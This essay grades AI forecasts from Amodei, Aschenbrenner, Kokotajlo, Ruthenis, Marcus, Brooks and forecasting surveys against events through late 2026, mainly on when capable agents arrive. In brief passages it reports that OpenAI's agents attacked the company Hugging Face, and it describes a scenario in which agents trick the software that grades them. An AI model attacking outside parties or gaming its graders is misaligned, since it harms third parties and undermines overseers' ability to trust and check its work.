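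OpenAI might also choose to be late. After its agents attacked the company Hugging Face, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects progress to depend increasingly on whether researchers can monitor their models, and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common. If OpenAI misses March 2028 because it chose to slow down, the miss will be weak evidence of how hard the technology was.

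### Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*

In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner wrote in June 2024 that the next improvements should take AI from chatbots to "something that looks more like drop-in remote worker replacements". The deadline, the end of 2027, is still a year away.

So far, only the first half of that claim, from chatbots to agents, has come true. An agent that completes about 41% of freelance projects to a professional standard is useful, but an employer would be concerned about a person who fell short on the other 59%. At the recent pace of improvement, this could change within a year. Agents also lack some abilities that freelance projects don't test, such as learning a company's habits over several months.

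The essay's claims about inputs have held up better. Reviewers who checked its figures in June 2025 found most of them roughly right, including annual growth of about half an order of magnitude (a factor of 3.2) in both computing power and the efficiency of algorithms. By mid-2026, investment exceeded the essay's projections. If investors agree, a company can make a spending forecast come true by spending the money, but it can't ensure that the resulting models will have the predicted abilities.

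Revenue is the most precise test of demand in *Situational Awareness*, which presents AI revenue of $100 billion a year at a single big tech company as plausible by mid-2026. Aschenbrenner assumed that a company would reach $10 billion in early 2025 and then double its revenue every six months, an extrapolation he called naive. Growing from $10 billion to $100 billion at that rate takes 3.3 doublings, or 20 months, which gives a date of about September 2026 rather than mid-2026.

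In March 2026, when the highest available estimate was $60 billion, one reviewer called this his clearest miss. A reader replied that being off by less than a factor of two wasn't so bad, especially with three months left. Another pointed out that Anthropic's revenue was only about $20 billion.

Newer figures make the miss look smaller. *Tracking the Singularity* (2026), an investors' newsletter, put Anthropic's annualized revenue above $40 billion in May. The company's securities filing implies annualized revenue of about $46 billion in the second quarter and $68 billion in the third, or roughly $56 billion at midyear. If revenue kept growing by 47% a quarter, as it did from the second quarter to the third, it passed $100 billion around mid-November. At half that growth rate, it will pass $100 billion in February 2027.

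The claim was therefore off by a little less than a factor of two at its deadline, and its date was perhaps four to eight months too early. OpenAI had been doubling every six months but fell behind that trend, with about $20 billion at the end of 2025 instead of nearly $40 billion. The claim came close for a reason Aschenbrenner didn't give, which is that Anthropic started from much less and grew twelvefold in a year. Anthropic wasn't a big tech company in 2024, so a strict grader could still ask for the same figure from Google or Microsoft.

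Epoch AI uses a growth rate of threefold a year for total frontier AI revenue, while Aschenbrenner's doublings amount to fourfold a year. At threefold, revenue would take 25 months to grow from $10 billion to $100 billion, instead of 20. The difference is small for a forecast of this kind, but it would grow with each further year of extrapolation.

The essay's worst error was about open models, which anyone can download, rather than agents. Aschenbrenner expected these models to fall behind as companies kept their methods secret, but by mid-2026 the best of them were only about three to six months behind. This affects when agents become widely available, because a capability that one company keeps to itself may reach everyone else within half a year.

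### Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like*

Kokotajlo's story from 2021 is now in its last month. It is the oldest of these predictions and was written more than a year before ChatGPT, so its timing deserves a closer look:

| In the story | In reality |
|---|---|
| 2022: people pay for chatbots that are fun but erratic | ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022; paid subscriptions followed in early 2023 |
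| 2024: the United States and China fight over chips, with export controls | Major American controls began in October 2022 |
| 2025: AI plays the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as human experts | Meta's Cicero played at a strong human level in November 2022 |
| 2025: developers care less about bigger models and more about letting them run longer before answering | OpenAI released its first such reasoning model in September 2024 |
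| 2026: AI assistants finally work for serious economic tasks | Coding agents did by 2025; general office agents do so in part |
| 2026: AI has not yet sped up the growth of the world economy | Right so far |

Kokotajlo's most impressive prediction is about models that run longer before answering. In 2021 most of the excitement was about making models larger, but in his story that approach runs into practical limits around 2023 and 2024. Letting a model work through a problem at length did become one of the main sources of progress, a few months earlier than in the story.

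The story is less accurate about how agents learn to act. In it, developers combine language models with the methods behind game-playing AI and train them on Diplomacy, then on more and more video games. One 2026 product is a companion that plays online games with its owner and chats about them. Real developers also used reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method behind game-playing AI, but much of their progress came from training on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. This helps to explain why the first agents that worked well were built for programming rather than gaming.

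Kokotajlo's clearest miss is on propaganda. His story, which devotes a lot of space to AI that censors and persuades, ends with the internet divided into separate regimes for the Western left, the Western right, China and Russia. China's internet was already largely separate in 2021, and Russia has since blocked many foreign sites. Some Americans have also moved to social networks that suit their politics. But most people on the American left and right still use the same search engines, video sites and chatbots, and no pair of rival AI systems controls what each side can read.

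That miss didn't affect the date for working assistants, because the technical part of the story doesn't depend on propaganda. The miss resembles the missing Chinese project in *AI 2027*. In both stories, Kokotajlo did well when he extended technical trends and worse when he guessed what governments and political movements would do with the results.

### Right about coding, early about offices?

In rough terms, optimists have been right about coding and too early about everything else, but there are exceptions. Amodei's predictions about coding were too early, even for his own company, and several of Kokotajlo's dates from 2021 were too late.

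Still, agents are worse at office work than at coding, and METR (2026) measured part of the gap. It used the same method as for software tasks and found that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter when an agent had to operate a computer by looking at the screen. Poor perception was one reason. An agent with a two-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of one to three minutes on these tasks, less time than many people need to book a hotel.

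The gap between screen work and software, a factor of 40 to 100, is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. If screen work improves as fast as software, doubling every four months, it trails software by 21 to 27 months. Anthropic launched Claude Code in February 2025, when its best model had a software horizon of about an hour and a half. Screen agents would reach the same horizon between November 2026 and May 2027, which would make Weil's claim about errands one to two years early. With the older doubling time of seven months, they would reach it in 2028 or around the start of 2029.

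The calculation could easily be too pessimistic, because companies have since trained their models heavily on screen work, and an agent that can connect directly to a hotel's booking system doesn't have to find the drop-down menu. It also covers only operating a computer. An office worker also has to know things like which supplier the boss distrusts, and METR's tasks don't measure that kind of knowledge in either field.

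Newport points out that many of the early dates were based on the assumption that skill at programming would easily carry over to other work. There was reason to expect this, since both involve long sequences of steps on a computer. But programming had two advantages that work in a travel agency or an accounts department lacks. Programs come with tests that show whether they work, and the people building agents were programmers themselves, so they could see at once what was going wrong.

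The pattern may also partly reflect who does the measuring. The best evidence that agents succeed at coding comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, which can count their own code and have reasons to publish good numbers. Much of the evidence that agents fail at office work comes from journalists and outside testers who were looking for mistakes. DX's survey and customers' spending on coding agents suggest that measurement doesn't explain the whole difference. But nobody has yet done the kind of study in an ordinary accounts department that METR did at Anthropic.

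## How the dates of sceptics have fared

Sceptics rarely predict a specific month for the arrival of working agents. Most of their predictions are of the form "not before 2030" or "only ever a tool", which makes them harder to grade than Amodei's six-month prediction for AI-written code.

A prediction of "not before 2030" can be proved wrong at any time before 2030 but confirmed only when 2030 arrives, so any earlier tally is misleading. If only settled predictions count, the sceptic's record can contain only failures. If every prediction that hasn't failed yet counts as a success, the record looks excellent even though those predictions could still fail.

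A shorter deadline can make a prediction easier to grade, but it doesn't always. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that AI would not, by the end of the year, write a paper from scratch that was good enough for a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science. By August the prediction already seemed to have failed, but Planned Obsolescence shows that it was hard to grade.

The prediction that AI will remain "only a tool" has no deadline and no agreed test. At OpenAI, agents still needed a person's help with many of their longer tasks. A sceptic can therefore call these agents tools, while an optimist can point to the tasks they completed without help.

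### Ruthenis's bear case

Ruthenis disclaims any timeline at the start of *A Bear Case* ("I don't know the timings"), but several of the claims do have dates, or can at least be compared with events:

| Claim in March 2025 | Deadline | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI will probably beat the FrontierMath benchmark | End of 2025 | At most about nine months late |
| Rival views of AI progress will lose their remaining plausibility | End of 2025 | Wrong |
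| GPT-5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 will be subtle improvements | 2029 for the last | Can't be graded as worded |
| Training on checkable tasks won't carry over to other tasks | None | Partly right |
| AI will reduce demand for junior programmers | None | Fewer in work, cause disputed |
| Present methods won't produce broad-scope agents | 2030s | Open |

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems run by Epoch AI. Ruthenis thought it "not that difficult" and mostly expected AI to beat it by the end of 2025, but allowed that this might take years. The post doesn't say what score would count as beating it. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4, the hardest part, and Epoch AI declared that tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Tier 4 didn't exist when Ruthenis wrote, so the problems Ruthenis had in mind were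 easier and may have been solved sooner. If Ruthenis was wrong, it was in expecting AI to improve too fast.

The second claim did much worse. Ruthenis wasn't fully committed to the bear case in March 2025, but expected the probability of the alternatives "to evaporate by this year's end". Instead, coding agents improved sharply just before the deadline. Fowler's *November Inflection* dates the turning point to November 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. It quotes the programmer Adam Tornhill, who stopped writing code by hand late that year after almost four decades.

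Karpathy changed his mind at about the same time. In October 2025 he complained of overpredictions and spoke of a decade of the agent. About three months later he was programming mostly in English and thought agents had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence" in December, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English*. His low opinion of the agents of the day was therefore out of date within a few months. This doesn't refute his remark about a decade, which runs to 2035 and could easily include good coding agents in its first year.

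The wording of the claim about GPT-6 makes it hard to disprove. Ruthenis meant models trained with roughly 1,000 and 10,000 times the computing power of GPT-4. OpenAI has since released a GPT-6, but the name doesn't show how much computing power was used to train it. The post also predicts "meaningless benchmark jumps", so a high benchmark score can't count against the prediction.

Ruthenis's view of checkable tasks has fared better. The post predicts that reinforcement learning will make language models reliable in some fixed settings and that they will "fall flat on their faces" outside them. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026, AI will have a 50% time horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. At 90% reliability, it predicts a horizon of hours or days. The shorter horizon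 is what a sceptic would expect, but the longer one is hard to reconcile with Ruthenis's statement that software agents break down once a codebase gets complex enough.

The main claim, that present methods won't produce broad-scope agents, is still open. Ruthenis expects somebody to find a different approach, which might be only "a slight tweak to the LLM architecture", so a working office agent that arrives in 2028 with a slightly tweaked architecture might not refute the prediction.

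In the comments under the post, one reader asked what would change Ruthenis's mind. Another complained that the answers, which included solving programming and finishing a Pokémon game in one go, amounted to waiting until AGI had arrived. A third defended the list, arguing that narrow programs have often passed the tests researchers chose, such as chess, so the tests still worth using are close to AGI itself. That defence is fair, but it means there would be almost no warning before Ruthenis's view was proved wrong.

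In *A Bear Case*, Ruthenis guesses that a new approach that leads to AGI will arrive in 5 to 15 years, or between 2030 and 2040. In January 2026, the median AGI date of Kokotajlo, the best-known optimist, was December 2030, which is inside that range. For a while, the two disagreed more about how AGI would come than about when.

### If mathematics is solved

Ruthenis wrote that if AI solves mathematics, "it might invalidate the rest of my predictions", but expected that it wouldn't.

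In May 2026 AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each, and hundreds of further results followed in October. On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that Anthropic's models had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof is 17.4 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that the Lean community verified it.

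Few people expected the apparent AI proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. Mowshowitz quotes the AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that a week earlier, forecasters still expected a proof in 2035. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, recalls being asked at dinner the night before whether it was still several years away.

Ruthenis doesn't define what it means for AI to have solved mathematics. AI has come close if it means settling the problems that mathematicians care about most, but it hasn't done so without mathematicians, at least for this proof. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, stresses that Alpöge guided the models over months.

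On the first reading, the rest of the bear case is suspended rather than wrong, which makes it hard to score. But Ruthenis deserves credit for naming the right warning sign twenty months in advance. The proof also weakens one of Ruthenis's standard replies to reports of AI discoveries, that scientists had picked a problem they already knew to be easy. Nobody thought the Riemann hypothesis was easy, and according to Yudkowsky it was the result people had most often named in advance as a sign of dangerously advanced AI.

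Marcus compares the proof to the chess computer Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov in 1997, which was astonishing but didn't generalise to much else. The proof depended on Lean and on a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics, and medicine and business have nothing like either. Yudkowsky thinks the same methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". The two largely agree that checkable work comes first, but they disagree about how much work is checkable. Yudkowsky thinks it includes improving AI itself, and that the improved AI could then be used to tackle everything else.

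De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, propose instead that a proof must give people insight and understanding. By that definition, AI hasn't proved the Riemann hypothesis. Their argument about what mathematics is for is serious, but a forecaster who had bet against an AI proof would still have to pay.

### Marcus's scorecards

Marcus publishes dated predictions every year and labels them by confidence. He made 25 for 2025, and a year later, in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he counted 16 of the 17 "high confidence" ones as correct.

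Marcus scored well, but the predictions were easy. The high-confidence list in *25 AI Predictions for 2025* includes continued copyright lawsuits, rising power consumption and little American regulation, which most optimists would also have predicted. It also includes no AGI in 2025. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 at the time, so he might have given the same outcome a 90% chance (an invented but plausible figure). Even if Marcus was certain, the result only slightly favours his view over Kokotajlo's.

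The predictions on which Marcus and the optimists disagreed are more useful. Elon Musk had guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by about the end of 2025, and it wasn't. Marcus correctly expected AI to replace less than 10% of the workforce that year, and probably less than 5%. He also expected agents to be "endlessly hyped" but "far from reliable, except possibly in very narrow use cases". He was right about errands and office work, as Newport also found. Whether he was right about programming depends on whether such a large profession counts as a very narrow use case.

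The count of 16 out of 17 excludes Marcus's less confident predictions. One was that the valuations of major AI companies could well start to fall in 2025, but OpenAI's rose sharply. He had already admitted, when he reviewed his predictions for 2024, that he had been "flat out wrong about investors".

For 2026 he predicted that AI would be an election issue in the American midterms for the first time. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) describes it as a newly prominent issue. He also predicted that people would remember 2025 as the year of the peak bubble. That looks at least ten months early, because the S&P 500 reached its record in October 2026. But he had added that valuations "may go up before they fall", so no rise can prove him wrong.

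Marcus's prediction that there would be no AGI in 2026 or 2027 depends on how AGI is defined, and he has done better than most sceptics by writing a definition down. In December 2024, he agreed on a bet about ten tasks with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus gives $2,000 to charity if AI can do at least eight of the tasks by the end of 2027, and Brundage gives $20,000 if it can't. A panel of judges decides, and a task counts if AI could do it with about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort, even if nobody has tried.

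Four of the tasks are things ordinary adults can do, such as following the plot of a new film. Others require AI to write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code, produce Pulitzer-calibre books and Oscar-calibre screenplays, or make Nobel-calibre discoveries. Marcus wins if AI fails at least three tasks, so he would win even if AI could write the code and follow the film but failed on books, screenplays and discoveries. The Riemann proof wouldn't clearly count as a discovery even if the judges thought it good enough, because the rules allow only "little or no human involvement".

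Because of the odds, a win for Marcus in 2027 would count heavily against Brundage's confidence but do little to support Marcus's view of AI. Brundage needs a 91% chance of eight successes (20 ÷ 22) to break even on average, so anyone who put the chance lower, even an optimist at 80%, should have preferred Marcus's side. Both men warn readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds.

In April 2026, Marcus wrote in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* that Claude Code was that advance, and he counted it as a vindication. He argues that it is an example of the "neurosymbolic" hybrids he has recommended for 25 years, rather than a pure language model, because leaked source code showed that it has a kernel of 3,167 lines of conventional code, full of if-then rules.

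Marcus already held this position before the event, and his 2025 list predicted that such hybrids would become more prominent. But the kernel probably didn't make the difference, since Claude Code came out in February 2025 and programmers date the big change to November, when it got a new model. A reader of Marcus's blog also pointed out that developers had surrounded language models with ordinary code almost from the start. If any agent with if-then rules counts as a hybrid, practically every agent does, and the claim that language models alone won't produce working agents can never be proved wrong. Which part makes an agent work also matters little to an employer who wants to know when one will be able to do the accounts.

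### Two slow stories with dates

Some sceptical scenarios give dates. In *Advanced AI*, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) wrote five scenarios for the Centre for Future Generations, none of which they present as the most likely future. In "The Plateau", companies run out of good training data, agents learn to trick the software that grades them, and investors lose patience.

The scenario's account of coding is accurate. In the scenario, coding agents are as routine in software teams as version control by mid-2026, and DX's data show that AI was writing about half of merged code by then. General-purpose agents lag behind in the scenario because each kind of task needs its own automatic grader, which also resembles what happened.

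The scenario is wrong about investment and about the plateau itself. In it, funding for large data centres gets harder to find around the start of 2026, and by late 2026 an "investment drought" stops companies from training larger models. Actual investment by mid-2026 was above even Aschenbrenner's projections. Investors did start to doubt AI's profits in the autumn, but most of a year later than in the scenario. Progress in late 2026 was also much faster than in the scenario, as the jump in Remote Labor Index scores shows.

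"The Plateau" is a slow scenario, but it has two endings, and a reader could cite it for or against working agents by the end of 2027. Its leading company begins a last, enormous training run early that year. In one ending, the run disappoints and AI shares crash. In the other, it works, and by mid-2027 there is an agent that operates "consistently and reliably over longer time horizons". A freely downloadable rival follows four months later.

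In January 2025 the blogger Steve Newman wrote a slow story and a fast one as a pair, in *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* In the slow one, the agents of 2025 are mostly poor, and pundits are still announcing "the Year of the Agent" well past 2030. In the fast one, results in 2025 are mixed and 2026 really is that year. Even then, Newman had trouble imagining AGI before the end of 2028. (He defines it as AI that can cost-effectively replace people in more than 95% of economic activity.)

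Newman then listed signs that would tell the two apart. On the fast path, he expected major progress on many of them in 2025 and on "more or less all of them in 2026". Here are six of them:

| Sign of the fast path | Position by early December 2026 | Which story it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman scores on very hard tests such as FrontierMath | Tier 4 saturated in September | Fast |
| Spending on data centres keeps multiplying | Above Aschenbrenner's projections | Fast |
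| AI does work that doesn't fit in a chat window | 41.3% of freelance projects | Fast, but incomplete |
| People hand over tasks that take hours | Common in coding, often with human help | Mixed |
| Adoption spreads beyond early adopters | Half of merged code, much less evidence elsewhere | Mixed |
| A breakthrough as big as reasoning models each year, ideally in continuous learning | Agents still don't learn a company's habits over months | Slow |

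The fast story fits better, though not on "more or less all" of the signs. Newman thought the most important question was how much AI speeds up AI research, but left it off his list because outsiders might not be able to see it. METR's report on Anthropic has since given them a partial view. In the slow story, AI makes researchers looking for breakthroughs only twice as fast by 2035. If METR is right that AI had made Anthropic's overall progress about 1.7 times as fast by October 2026, the real speed-up is already close to what the slow story expects nine years later.

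### Brooks and the driverless taxi

The roboticist Rodney Brooks has the longest record. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and space travel, and promised to grade them every year until 2050. Most have a "no earlier than" (NET) year, and some also have a "by" date.

A "no earlier than" (NET) prediction can't fail by being too optimistic. Brooks predicted that electric cars would reach 30% of American car sales no earlier than 2027. In 2025 they had less than 8.5%, so he marked the prediction as correct, while calling it "probably wildly optimistic". It will still count as a success if the figure reaches 30% in 2045. A "by" prediction fails if the event is late, as happened with his prediction that tourist flights to the edge of space would be more than weekly by 2026. His best prediction about AI had both kinds of date. He predicted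 that the field would agree on its next big thing after deep learning between 2023 and 2027, and large language models arrived at the start of that window. He admits that he was lucky with the year and had no idea what the big thing would be.

In 2018, Brooks predicted that a driverless taxi service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points, even one limited to part of one major city, would arrive no earlier than 2032. By the start of 2025, Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this". Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, doesn't count it because people still help the cars. Remote staff tell a car what to do when its software can't handle a situation, and gig workers earn around $20 for jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open. During a power cut in December 2025, so many cars requested confirmation from staff at dark traffic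 lights that some blocked intersections.

Brooks has a point, since a taxi company that needs a large remote staff saves less by having no drivers. But in July 2026, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he relaxed the definition to include Waymo-style services when judging a different prediction, that driverless taxi services would reach 50 of the 100 biggest American cities no earlier than 2028. He still declared that prediction correct, eighteen months before its deadline. Relaxing the definition was generous, because it made the prediction easier to refute. If he also applied it to his 2032 date, though, that date would be wrong by about eight years, setting aside his complaint that Waymo still doesn't always drop him at his door.

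Brooks will probably be right that Waymo won't reach 50 cities by the end of 2027, but this is not yet certain. He assumed it would be in ten cities by the end of 2026 and did not expect it to multiply that by five in a year. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that it was already in 14 by 2 September, up from five at the start of the year. In October, Waymo announced in *From the road* (2026) that anyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa could now hail a ride. If Waymo keeps adding cities at the rate it did from January to August, it will have about 32 by the end of 2027. If the number of cities instead keeps growing by the same percentage, it will pass 50 around July 2027. The lower figure is more plausible because each city needs its own cars, depots and permissions.

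He was also far closer than the people he argued with. His scorecard lists twenty predictions about self-driving cars that major executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his count none has come true.

### Where adoption lagged

Brooks explains such failures in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, a post from August 2026. A new research idea takes 10 to 20 years to become a solid demonstration. Hype moves much faster. In mid-2025 no bus in San Francisco carried an advertisement for AI agents, and a year later nearly every AI advertisement on a bus was for them. Software takes 20 years or more to go from a well-engineered product to mass use, and reshaping the economy takes over 50. He thinks people go wrong when they see progress at one of these speeds and assume the others will match it.

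Driverless cars are a good example of this. In 1987 Brooks saw a talk about a car driving itself on a German motorway, and in 2012 he rode in a forerunner of Waymo's cars. Fourteen years after that ride, Waymo's service covers 14 cities.

Coding agents fit Brooks's rule badly. Other companies reached Anthropic's 50% share of AI-written code about seven months after Anthropic did, while the rule would allow decades. When a reader suggested to Brooks that the cycles might be getting shorter, he replied that everyone makes the mistake of thinking "this time is different". That may be good advice on average, but it isn't evidence about agents, which need no factories and run on computers that companies already own.

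The sceptics' case is stronger on what happens after the code is written. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that software releases rose far less than coding activity. American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, the year AI proved the Riemann hypothesis. This evidence would fit the early years of Narayanan and Kapoor's slow adoption, or Ruthenis's world of useful tools. It would also fit the first year of a fast S-curve, in which 8% of employers have adopted a working agent and the rest are still deciding what to do.

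## What surveys, tournaments and larger samples show

The predictions of Amodei, Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo are famous partly because they were bold. Hardly anyone remembers forecasts from 2024 that coding agents would get moderately better.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), which logs "the loudest public predictions about AI", shows how this affects a record. By September 2026 its makers had settled five predictions and counted one as a hit, that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The misses were Altman's prediction about agents, Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code, Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's that radiologists would become obsolete. The success rate was 20%, compared with 48% for the State of AI Report, whose writers make up to ten predictions every year. But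 five predictions are too few to establish a rate, because a forecaster who is right half the time would get at least four out of five wrong about 19% of the time.

Surveys and tournaments avoid this kind of selection because the organisers choose the questions before anyone knows the answers and then score the forecasts on every question.

### The AI Digest survey

Around the start of 2025, AI Digest asked people to forecast where AI would stand at the end of the year. It recruited 421 participants, mainly through its AI newsletter and the social network X. According to Epoch AI, 73% of them said they had professional or academic experience in AI, but four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction.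 These views are common among people who worry about AI safety and much rarer elsewhere.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning problems (human expert = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software problems | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
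| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

Respondents' benchmark forecasts were good. AI made 1.06 times the predicted gain on RE-Bench, 1.04 times on FrontierMath, 1.35 times on OSWorld and 1.74 times on Cybench. On SWE-bench Verified, where *AI 2027* also predicted too much progress, it made only 0.56 times the predicted gain. The average across the five benchmarks was 1.15 times the predicted gain, so respondents as a group were slightly too cautious.

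Some of this accuracy was luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and o3 raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10% too high among those who answered afterwards. These errors offset each other, so the overall median was nearly perfect.

Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result, and a little over a third did. Across the five benchmarks, 81% of the ranges contained the result, almost exactly the 80% expected with good calibration. For revenue, only 58% did.

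### Test scores and real-world effects

Revenue was much harder to predict, partly because the starting figure was out of date. It used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and the three companies' revenue had probably reached about $6.4 billion by December. Many respondents also underestimated growth. They expected revenue to double or triple, which would have brought it to at most $19.2 billion even from the correct starting figure, but it grew 4.8 times in the year.

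Forecasts of public concern, by contrast, were too high. Respondents expected 2% of Americans to call technology the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share. This is a demanding measure of concern, since someone can be much more worried about AI than a year ago and still name inflation first.

The survey also asked for the chance that OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median answers were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time, though three related questions are a very small sample.

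So respondents predicted test scores well and most of what happened outside the tests poorly. They didn't consistently exaggerate AI's effects. They overestimated public alarm, but they underestimated danger and far underestimated revenue.

The State of AI Report, which has 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses, has a similar weak spot. When its writers sorted their forecasts from 2018 to 2024 by topic, the forecasts scored 75% on industry and 63% on research, counting a partial as half a hit, but only 38% on geopolitics and on investment. Those two topics had just four forecasts each, so changing one miss to a hit would have raised either score to about 63%. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds the same division in Kokotajlo's 2021 story and argues that it matters more each year, because politics, the economy and culture increasingly determine what happens with AI.

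A few of the State of AI forecasts concern agents directly, and State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) gives the verdicts:

| Forecast | Due | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Self-improving agents far outdo the previous best in a complex environment | 2024 | Miss |
| A major conference or workshop accepts a paper generated by an "AI Scientist" | 2025 | Hit |
| Agents make a meaningful scientific discovery from start to finish | 2026 | Partial |
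| A major retailer gets over 5% of online sales from purchases by agents, and spending on AI-agent advertising reaches $5 billion | 2026 | Miss |

The forecast that came true required one workshop to accept one paper. The shopping forecast, which missed, was about adoption, since it depended on millions of people letting an agent spend their money.

### Early and late timelines

AI Digest's respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well on the benchmark questions as those who expected them later. Those who expected them later had a slightly better average score, 0.06 against −0.01, on a leaderboard that ran from about −6 to 2. If the two groups were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large 39% of the time.

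This makes it harder to use benchmarks to settle when agents will arrive. People with early dates tended to forecast higher scores, but someone can expect scores to rise rapidly and still have a late date because they think scores reveal little about real jobs. Epoch AI gives the example of Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who has argued that human-level AI is decades away. Erdil and Lifland disagree about how much a high score means, so another year of high scores won't make them agree.

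### The persuasion tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were experts on subjects such as AI, climate change and nuclear weapons, and superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier contests about world politics. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 questions, out of 172, that had answers. These are the probabilities that participants gave to what AI went on to do:

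| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The Olympiad result alone favours the experts by 3.7 to 1 on the ratio test for comparing two forecasters. Multiplying the ratios for all four results gives about 65 to 1, but this overstates the evidence because all four results reflect the same surprise. The experts didn't do well either. A forecaster who had given the Olympiad gold a 50% chance would have beaten them by almost 6 to 1.

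Over all 38 questions, though, the two groups were about equally accurate, partly because the experts' greater optimism about technology helped them on AI but hurt them on climate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured a tiny fraction of what either group expected, and the experts' forecast was again the more optimistic.

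Individual participants did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and another that extended the current trend. The group's median was more accurate than individuals by about one standard deviation, but it didn't clearly beat the trend rule. The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities. Still, a forecaster who rejects a trend line over two or three years should have a specific reason.

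The tournament also showed almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-run questions and their estimates of long-run risk. The most accurate forecasters didn't share a view of the long run, so a reader can't simply adopt theirs.

A good general forecasting record also does not guarantee a good record on AI. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions from four forecasting platforms. Events happened about as often as the crowds' probabilities implied, but in some highly consequential areas those probabilities were consistently too high or too low. Superforecasters became known for their forecasts of world politics, but in this tournament they predicted slower AI progress than actually occurred.

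### LEAP

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduces the institute's current project, LEAP, which runs monthly surveys of more than 330 experts, 60 superforecasters and members of the public. The experts include computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people from AI companies, so the panel is much less dominated by AI-safety circles than the AI Digest survey.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports much later dates. Its survey, run in April and May 2026, defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks, and costs at most five times as much as a person. Experts gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the experts'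 median year was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

The headline year, 2050, assumes that the event happens at all, so it is earlier than the overall median. On the same assumption, experts gave a 25% chance of 2039 or earlier and a 75% chance of 2065 or earlier. Multiplying by the 80% chance that it happens gives a 20% chance by 2039 and 40% by 2050, so the overall median falls in the late 2050s. This estimate is rough because it treats the panel's medians as one person's beliefs.

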